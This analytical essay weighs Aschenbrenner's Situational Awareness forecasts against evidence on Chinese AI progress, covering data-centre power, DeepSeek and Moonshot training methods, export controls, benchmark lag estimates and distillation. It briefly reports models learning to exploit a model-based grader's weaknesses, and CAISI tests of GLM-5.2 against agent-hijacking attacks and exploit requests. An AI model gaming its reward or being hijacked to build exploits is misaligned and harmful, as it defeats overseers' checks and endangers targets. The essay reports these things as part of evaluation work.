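Aschenbrenner's power argument was mainly about clusters far larger than any yet built. The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, while he forecast 10 GW for that year. It might still provide as much computing power as he expected, because he assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and only modest gains in efficiency. Colossus 2 already needs 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If Nvidia's claim for Rubin held for the arithmetic used in training, ten million H100-equivalents would need about 1.6 GW. Aschenbrenner also noted that power would be much easier to find if developers could spread one training run over many sites, which would make the size of any single site less important.

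Epoch AI could also have missed some data centres, most likely small or well-hidden ones. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79%. An image of a spinning fan also can't show what the chips are being used for, or how heavily. Epoch AI says that data centres' average power draw is typically 60 to 80% of their capacity. A secret Chinese cluster could be larger than Horinger, but it would need chips from the same limited supply.

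By 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year, American developers could have enough chips for Aschenbrenner's largest cluster but too little electricity to run them. China would have enough electricity but too few chips. In Epoch AI's very optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. At Horinger's efficiency, these would need 25 to 38 GW, less than half of the thermal capacity that China added in 2025.

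## What Chinese developers' technical papers show

China's shortage of chips would matter less if its developers could build good models with fewer of them. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead in the methods for doing this. He also expected every developer to reach a "data wall", where the useful text on the internet runs out and a larger cluster no longer produces a better model. He predicted that American labs would get past the wall with new methods, probably based on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and that China would stay stuck unless it stole those methods.

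Within eight months of that forecast, DeepSeek had published two papers relevant to both claims. The leading American labs had mostly stopped publishing their methods by then, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, but DeepSeek described its own in detail and let anyone download its weights. Outsiders can therefore check how large its models are and how well they work, though they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figures for how much text and chip time it used to train them.

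### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Much of the paper is about getting by with less arithmetic, less memory and slower connections between chips.

The largest saving in arithmetic comes from a design called mixture of experts. In most layers, many small networks, called experts, replace one large one. For each token, a router scores the experts, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The model therefore uses only 37 billion parameters on any one token, about one in 18. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them take longer to finish, and the other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the scores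 after each training step, lowering them slightly for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

The saving in memory matters most when the model generates text. To produce each new token, a model uses information about all the earlier ones, and an ordinary model keeps a large set of numbers for each of them in the chip's memory. DeepSeek's model stores a compressed version and computes the rest from it when needed. DeepSeek had already used this technique and its version of mixture of experts in V2, released in May 2024, a month before Situational Awareness.

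DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can make the software round the values scaled with it badly. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so a large value affects only its own group. It also found that Nvidia's H800 chip adds up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of almost 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

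The H800 had slow links between chips because of the 2022 export rules. With the model's experts spread over many machines, exchanging data took the chips about as long as computing. DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the work so that the chips did both at once, and limited each token to four machines.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, which implies that each H800 averaged 343 trillion operations a second. That is about 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak, an ordinary speed for a large training run. The reported chips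 were therefore sufficient, and there is no need to assume that DeepSeek used hidden ones.

The best American open model of the time was Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024. It uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, and Meta reported training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, between 11 and 12 times as many as for V3, but V3 did better in DeepSeek's tests.

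This comparison makes DeepSeek's achievement look larger than it was. Meta had chosen a simple, expensive design, and Aschenbrenner himself listed mixture of experts among the techniques that were already public. American companies with closed models may have been using it too. But the comparison shows that a Chinese company could make better use of published ideas than one of the richest American developers.

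The famous $5.576 million cost figure for DeepSeek's V3 comes from multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Those hours include 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for the final stage of training. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries. In the final stage, V3 learned from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours don't include training that model.

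*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a much larger figure from SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis also estimated that they had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, these would equal only about 24,500 H100s in computing power. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek could not have said it owned H100s without admitting to a breach of US law.

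The two figures are consistent, since one is the price of a single successful run on 2,048 chips and the other is what it may have cost to own a whole research lab's hardware. The second is the better guide to what a newcomer would need, because finding the right design takes more than one attempt. Epoch AI has compared total research compute with final training runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, by matching each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later.

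DeepSeek probably told the truth about the chips it used to train V3. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's techniques make sense only for chips with slow links between them, such as the H800. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, though it doesn't rule out other chips elsewhere in the company.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results instead of examples to imitate. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September.

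The training starts with a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a coding task with tests. The model writes 16 attempts. The program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, with a smaller complication for format that doesn't matter here. DeepSeek then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

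If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can change in one step. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, needs a second large model to predict the rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the compute that model would need.

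DeepSeek first applied this to the V3 base model, without showing it any human examples of reasoning, to produce R1-Zero. Its score on AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers brought it to 86.7%. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and more often checked and corrected its own work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, with these results:

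| Version | What DeepSeek had added | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | A few thousand readable examples, starting again from V3 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | More examples, including writing and general questions | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general helpfulness | 79.8% | 87.6% |

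R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at competition maths. Nearly all of its skill there came from the reinforcement learning, and the later work mainly made the model pleasant to use.

R1-Zero's reasoning built on abilities that its base model, V3, already had. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so V3 must already have been able to succeed occasionally. DeepSeek says V3 was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose, but accepts that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

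### Whether this was the secret worth stealing

OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model of this kind, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, just over four months later.

R1 fits Aschenbrenner's description of the "next paradigm" well. He expected American labs to find an equivalent for general intelligence of the self-play that made DeepMind's AlphaGo so strong at Go, and he named reinforcement learning first among the likely routes. R1's training also gets around part of the data wall, because the model learns from solutions it produces itself. DeepSeek lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions for R1's reinforcement learning, a tiny amount compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of text. About a year and a half later, DeepSeek described reasoning models as a new paradigm and credited both OpenAI's work and its own.

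The match is incomplete because the method needs answers that a program can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it is hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. If another model grades the answers, the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses. R1 was also only slightly better than V3 at software engineering, where tests take so long to run that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. An AI that could take over research would need to be good at these slower, harder-to-check tasks.

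Published information explains much of DeepSeek's rapid progress. Researchers had described reinforcement learning for language models, and the benefits of step-by-step reasoning, years before. DeepSeek had published GRPO, its reinforcement learning algorithm, in early 2024, months before o1 appeared. OpenAI kept o1's method and full reasoning hidden, but it announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length. Other developers therefore knew that the approach worked, which is often the most expensive thing to find out.

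There is also good evidence of original work. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for maths, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding only the final result leads to long chains of reasoning. CSIS reports that American university researchers reproduced some of the results in both papers. It concludes that American companies had already found some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret, but that others were new. DeepSeek's technical team also seems to have studied and trained almost entirely in China, so there are fewer obvious ways for secrets from San Francisco to have reached it.

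R1 can be explained without a leak, though this evidence doesn't rule one out. A company's account of its own inventions is not independent evidence, and a successful reproduction shows that a method works, not who thought of it. But R1's central idea is simple enough to pass on in a short conversation, as Aschenbrenner feared, and simple enough for a capable team to have thought of it unaided. R1 also appeared more than four months before the start of the 12-to-24-month period in which he expected the leak. The most convincing explanation is a combination of published work, OpenAI's demonstration and DeepSeek's own research. The papers can't establish how much Chinese developers have gained by training on American models' answers; the evidence for that is in the account logs.

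### The models of 2025 and 2026

Chinese papers published after R1 show developers working steadily on the same problems, mostly at modest scale. They don't show developers falling behind or waiting for the next American idea, which would be likely if R1 had been a lucky hit. The table applies the six-operations rule to models whose developers have published the necessary numbers. For the later models, those numbers come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

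| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

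These estimates leave out reinforcement learning and the extra compute needed to handle long documents. By these estimates, DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 took about a quarter of the pretraining compute that Meta had used two years earlier. The smaller V4-Flash took less compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base version beats that of V3.2, an update of V3, on most benchmarks.

The token counts are also evidence against the idea that China would get stuck at the data wall. DeepSeek more than doubled its training text between V3 and V4. The internet has few examples of AI agents using tools, and Moonshot built a large system to generate synthetic ones. The data wall hadn't stopped Chinese developers by 2026, though they may still reach it, since Epoch AI expected the supply of human text to level off around 2028.

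V4's main advance is processing very long documents with less computation and memory. It merges the stored information about neighbouring tokens, then either uses only the most relevant parts or compresses the whole document more heavily and uses all of it. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and needs 10% as much memory for the earlier tokens. The memory saving is especially useful in China, which can't get enough fast memory.

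DeepSeek also changed how information passes between layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running signal. Other researchers had proposed splitting the signal into several streams that each layer can mix, but DeepSeek found that training deep models this way was often unstable. Its remedy was to require that the table of numbers used to mix the streams have no negative entries and that every row and column sum to one. This keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal, however many layers repeat it.

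Moonshot found a different solution for the same component in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Each layer can directly fetch the results of earlier groups of layers, instead of relying on what remains of them in the running signal. Because the two Chinese companies solved the same problem in different ways, they seem much more likely to have done their own research than to have copied a stolen design.

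Chinese developers also borrow openly from each other. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's paper, traces K3's compressed attention memory to DeepSeek-V2 and its method of balancing experts to DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot replaced DeepSeek's small, fixed corrections to the experts' scores with ones calculated from the distribution of the scores. DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon, a training method that Moonshot had adapted for K2. Aschenbrenner predicted that secrecy would open a gap between American labs and everyone else, but he didn't foresee that Chinese labs would keep publishing and build on each other's results. American labs can read the papers too, and CSIS found in early 2025 that American companies were already adapting DeepSeek's techniques.

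K3 is much larger than its predecessors. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examined the files Moonshot released, reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. If Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the speed V3's chips achieved, that would take about 7,700 H800s three months. This rough illustration suggests that one such run needs well under 1% of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

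DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning. Moonshot's model team, writing as Kimi (2026), says K3 still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Companies seldom understate their own products, so the real gaps are probably at least as large as these developers admit. Still, DeepSeek's estimate is far below the gap of years that Aschenbrenner expected.

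DeepSeek kept improving V4 after its release. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The original flagship, V4-Pro, scored 149.1, and a later version labelled 0813 scored 155.3. V4.1 Flash, from the smaller and cheaper line, scored 154.9, overtaking the original V4-Pro within the year.

### Cheap models and scarce chips

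When R1 became famous in January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had matched American models with a few thousand weakened chips.

V3 is good evidence against the first version of the controls. Officials hadn't realised how quickly Nvidia could meet the October 2022 limits by slowing only the links between its chips. CSIS reports that Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing tiny fuses on finished chips, and that the H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't close the gap until October 2023. High-Flyer also had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls existed. V3 therefore can't show what a Chinese developer would achieve without a large stock of good American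 chips.

CSIS argues that the low cost was no surprise either. It cites an older Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, so somebody was bound to produce a cheaper model by the end of 2024. CSIS was surprised that the company was Chinese. American labs could have made similar savings but used the efficiency gains to build better models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise said that when training becomes more efficient, companies usually spend more on it because a more capable model is worth so much.

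Moonshot's choices support this second reading. The K3 report argues that open models had stopped growing at around one trillion parameters and that better training afterwards could not make up for it. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and data make it 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. But *Kimi K3*, a summary of the report, shows that active parameters rose from 32.6 billion to 104.2 billion, a factor of 3.2. The compute for each token therefore grew by more than the efficiency did, even before counting any additional text. Moonshot would not have built such a model if it believed clever methods could replace chips.

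There are other signs of the shortage. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it didn't have enough compute to serve them. It also recalibrated one public benchmark for the H20 and ran another on H20s, although the official version uses H100s. K3 wasn't especially cheap to use, either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts it with R1 because Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens and did not sell K3 as a discount alternative.

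Supporters of the first reading can reply that K3 came close to the frontier almost three years after Washington tightened the rules. This is a serious point, but it is weaker if Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's newest chips abroad, as the White House alleges. The best-supported conclusion is that the controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train larger models and serve more users, but have not stopped them from reaching each new level of capability soon after American companies do.

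### How fast algorithms improve

Aschenbrenner's estimate that algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year now looks low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates a yearly gain of about sixfold. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having a cluster 36 times larger, rather than ten times. Aschenbrenner was right that algorithms would matter enormously, and if anything he understated the value of a secure lead.

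But a lead of a few months is worth far less than Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100 times as much compute. If better American methods explained all of V4-Pro's lag of three to six months, they would be worth 1.6 to 2.4 times as much compute at Ho's rate. Some of the lag must come from having fewer chips, so the American edge in methods is probably even smaller.

Faster progress also shortens the time that a chip advantage can delay a rival from reaching a given capability. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need two years to match the rival's current results at Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, but only about 15 months at Ho's. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in the year between K2 and K3 is lower than either rate, but it covers only the efficiency of scaling up the base model and leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning.

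On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. V4-Pro's pretraining took about a tenth of that, so for many models the gap in training compute may be much narrower than the gap between the two countries' total chip stocks.

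Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a lab with ten times as many chips can try many more ideas. Chinese labs can save some of that effort by reading one another's papers and watching which American approaches succeed. This will be harder if American labs increasingly use their chips to run AI researchers and don't publish the results.

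## Benchmark tests of the gap

Developers have reasons to overstate or understate their own position, so outsiders' tests are a better guide to how far China trails. In 2024 Aschenbrenner measured the gap by comparing two release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and 01.AI released Yi-Large, the Chinese model he placed in the same class, on May 13, 2024, which put China 14 months behind. Evaluators still use much the same method to calculate the frontier lag. They test a new Chinese model, find the first American model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases.

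### From scores to months

In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, and GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, a lag of six months. On hacking tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

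A lag calculated this way changes abruptly whenever a new model comes out. CAISI had earlier rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, as equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. By CAISI's tests, China was therefore more than ten months behind on June 15 and six months behind the next day. Evaluators usually publish soon after a Chinese release, when the lag is at its shortest.

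The lag also measures only past progress. In June, GLM-5.2 reached the level an American model had reached in December, but that doesn't mean a Chinese model would match June's best American models by the following December.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides the longest record of the gap. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from an American developer. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored just under GPT-5's 150 points about eight months after GPT-5's release, which agrees with CAISI's tests of V4 Pro.

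Individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly as wide as the improvement of about eight points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI seven or eight months. An estimated lag based on one pair of models could easily be wrong by several months.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the same index to compare models with downloadable weights against closed ones. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an analysis from October 2025. This lag is only a rough proxy for China's position because, although most of the best open models are Chinese, the comparison groups models by how they are released rather than by country.

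### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup. On agentic tasks, CAISI gave the models the same software tools and a fixed token budget.

To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

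chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability into a score similar to a chess rating, in which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
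|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three school maths competitions (average) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (non-public software tasks) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly private) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
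| Overall rating | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

V4 Pro trails by only a few points in maths, where all four models score so close to the maximum that the tests can hardly separate them. The eight-month lag comes mostly from the private software tasks, the puzzles and the hacking tests, and CAISI had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from part of the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own paper, V4 Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's eight-month figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

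V4 Pro did better on cost. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025 CAISI had found that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones on cost, performance and security.

The estimated lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, perhaps more because the tests changed than because the models improved. The two models' scores are within the margin of error on the seven non-hacking benchmarks that CAISI gave to both. On PortBench, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro scored 44%. But for GLM-5.2, CAISI dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro was weak, and added a second hacking benchmark. Changes like these can move the estimate by months without any progress in China.

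GLM-5.2's security results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack it while it worked as an agent, and it resisted new attacks for longer than other open models, though not for as long as American closed models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits as an agent, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove its refusals altogether.

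CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76%. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

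The other test was to attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models with public results did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder for all three models.

K3 had seemed to be ahead a week earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, the successor to the LMSYS voting site. K3 could match the best American models at making web pages that people like and still be well behind them at carrying out a long, difficult attack.

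### The Artificial Analysis index in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's K3 ranked third on the index in July. On October 23, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It ranked fourth overall, three points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

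EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the difference was 11 to 12 points by December 4. It had grown over the previous six weeks because American companies released stronger models, though changes to the index may also have contributed. EconoTimes also cites a separate measure, Progress Index v1, on which K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days. Three months would be a short lag, but it is the lag behind the frontier only if no other American model had reached that level earlier.

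Artificial Analysis also rates Chinese models much higher on hacking than CAISI does. 박 reports that a DeepSeek model came second in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity ranking. The two organizations tested different models on different tasks, so their results don't directly conflict. Testing conditions may also matter, because CAISI tests American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, while the public versions may refuse or block some of the tasks.

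### The estimates from DeepSeek

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that China's AI industry was six to 18 months behind America's, mainly because it lacked computing power rather than talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). In October, according to press reports, DeepSeek researchers put the gap at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if Chinese companies could no longer train on the outputs of American models.

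DeepSeek's V4 paper also gives a range of three to six months, so only the nine-month figure in the October estimate is new. If losing access to American outputs explained the whole increase, distillation would be worth three to six months to Chinese developers, about as much as the entire gap they admit to. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) links the possible lag of up to nine months to export controls and the state of Chinese chips as well. The researchers' estimate is an informed judgement, not a test result, and should carry less weight than CAISI's or Epoch AI's.

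Early signs suggest the lag could grow. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and attributes them to new US rules on foreign data centres and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation. A postponed release automatically lengthens the lag, but the lag would shrink again if the delayed model turned out to be good.

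### How far to trust the tests

Developers can train on public benchmarks or on very similar questions, and CAISI's software results look at first like evidence that Chinese companies do this. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. Z.ai says GLM-5.2's coding ability is between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

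However, GPT-5.4 mini scores almost the same as V4 Pro, with 73% on the public software benchmark and 41% on the private one, so the pattern may be common to cheaper models in general. PortBench may also be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Whatever the cause, someone who looked only at the public benchmark would underestimate the gap. K3's results in the simulated network suggest that the gap is also wider on long, unfamiliar tasks.

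The evaluators and those who publicise their results also have interests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls and wants to show that they are working, and an eight-month lead helps it do so. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, reports a record-low difference of about 3%. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index.

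These near-equal percentages are consistent with a lag of several months. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on each of CAISI's maths competitions, yet CAISI estimated that its overall ability was eight months behind. CAISI may be biased, but Epoch AI's similar result for V4 Pro is some reassurance. Moonshot's own choice of tests was far more favourable to K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 by scaling01's count.

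Most of these comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released publicly. If an American developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer waits one month, a public lag of six months means a real lag of eight. Nobody outside the companies knows the right correction. CAISI's July report included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the browser exploits, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, but it led GPT-5.5 by only two points on the private software tasks. Tests of public models can therefore understate the American lead much more in some fields than in others.

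### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months is the age of the matching American model, but the difference in ability also depends on how fast American models have improved since. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. If China's lag fell from 14 months to about seven while the pace of progress nearly doubled, the gap in points would be about the same as in 2024.

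The pace may have risen again. METR, an independent evaluator with access to some of Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

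A six-month lag would be a larger gap in capability if progress sped up, and CAISI's ratings give an idea of how much larger. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, the American frontier gained about 460 points in roughly eight months, or 57 a month. At that pace, a six-month lag is about 345 points, which gives the leader seven times the follower's odds of solving a task. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would be 690 points, or about 50 times the odds.

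METR studied only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't necessarily mean equally fast progress on messy ones. A constant lag in months would also mean that Chinese developers had sped up by the same factor. If they relied only on their own work and kept their old pace, that lag would grow as well.

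### How close is a near-peer?

Situational Awareness gives no threshold for near-peer status, but its safety argument implies one. In that argument, the United States could pause for six months without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro would leave a two-month lead after a six-month pause, which Aschenbrenner considered too short. Its estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 would leave no lead. If the lag were three months, the lower end of the DeepSeek estimate, China would pull ahead during the pause. Only the upper part of Liang's range, which extends to 18 months, would leave much of a lead. By this standard, China is a near-peer under most estimates.

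This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace while American developers paused. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it matters more how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish what China could do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. If much of China's progress comes from following American models, an American pause would slow China too.

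The steady lag is weak evidence of copying. When American progress nearly doubled in speed, Chinese progress must have sped up about as much to stay several months behind. Copying would explain this, but so would Chinese researchers learning from published methods or finding the same improvements themselves.

China could be close enough to make a pause risky without being close enough to win. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. Aschenbrenner estimates that six months during an intelligence explosion would be worth more than five years of ordinary military progress. A six-month lag could therefore leave China with little chance of catching up, even if the United States had no safe time to pause.

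## Account logs, trials and security assessments

Chinese developers could stay a few months behind American ones by copying their work. They could steal a model's weights, learn the algorithmic secrets behind it, or distill it, which means collecting millions of its answers and training their own model on them. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness treats weights and algorithmic secrets as the two assets that labs have to protect. He did not foresee how heavily Chinese companies would use distillation, which does not require espionage because American companies sell the answers.

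Distillation leaves traces in the seller's account logs, and American companies published a good deal of evidence from those logs in 2026. The public evidence on stolen secrets comes mainly from one criminal case and a few break-ins. Outsiders have little more than estimates of how well the labs could resist a theft of model weights.

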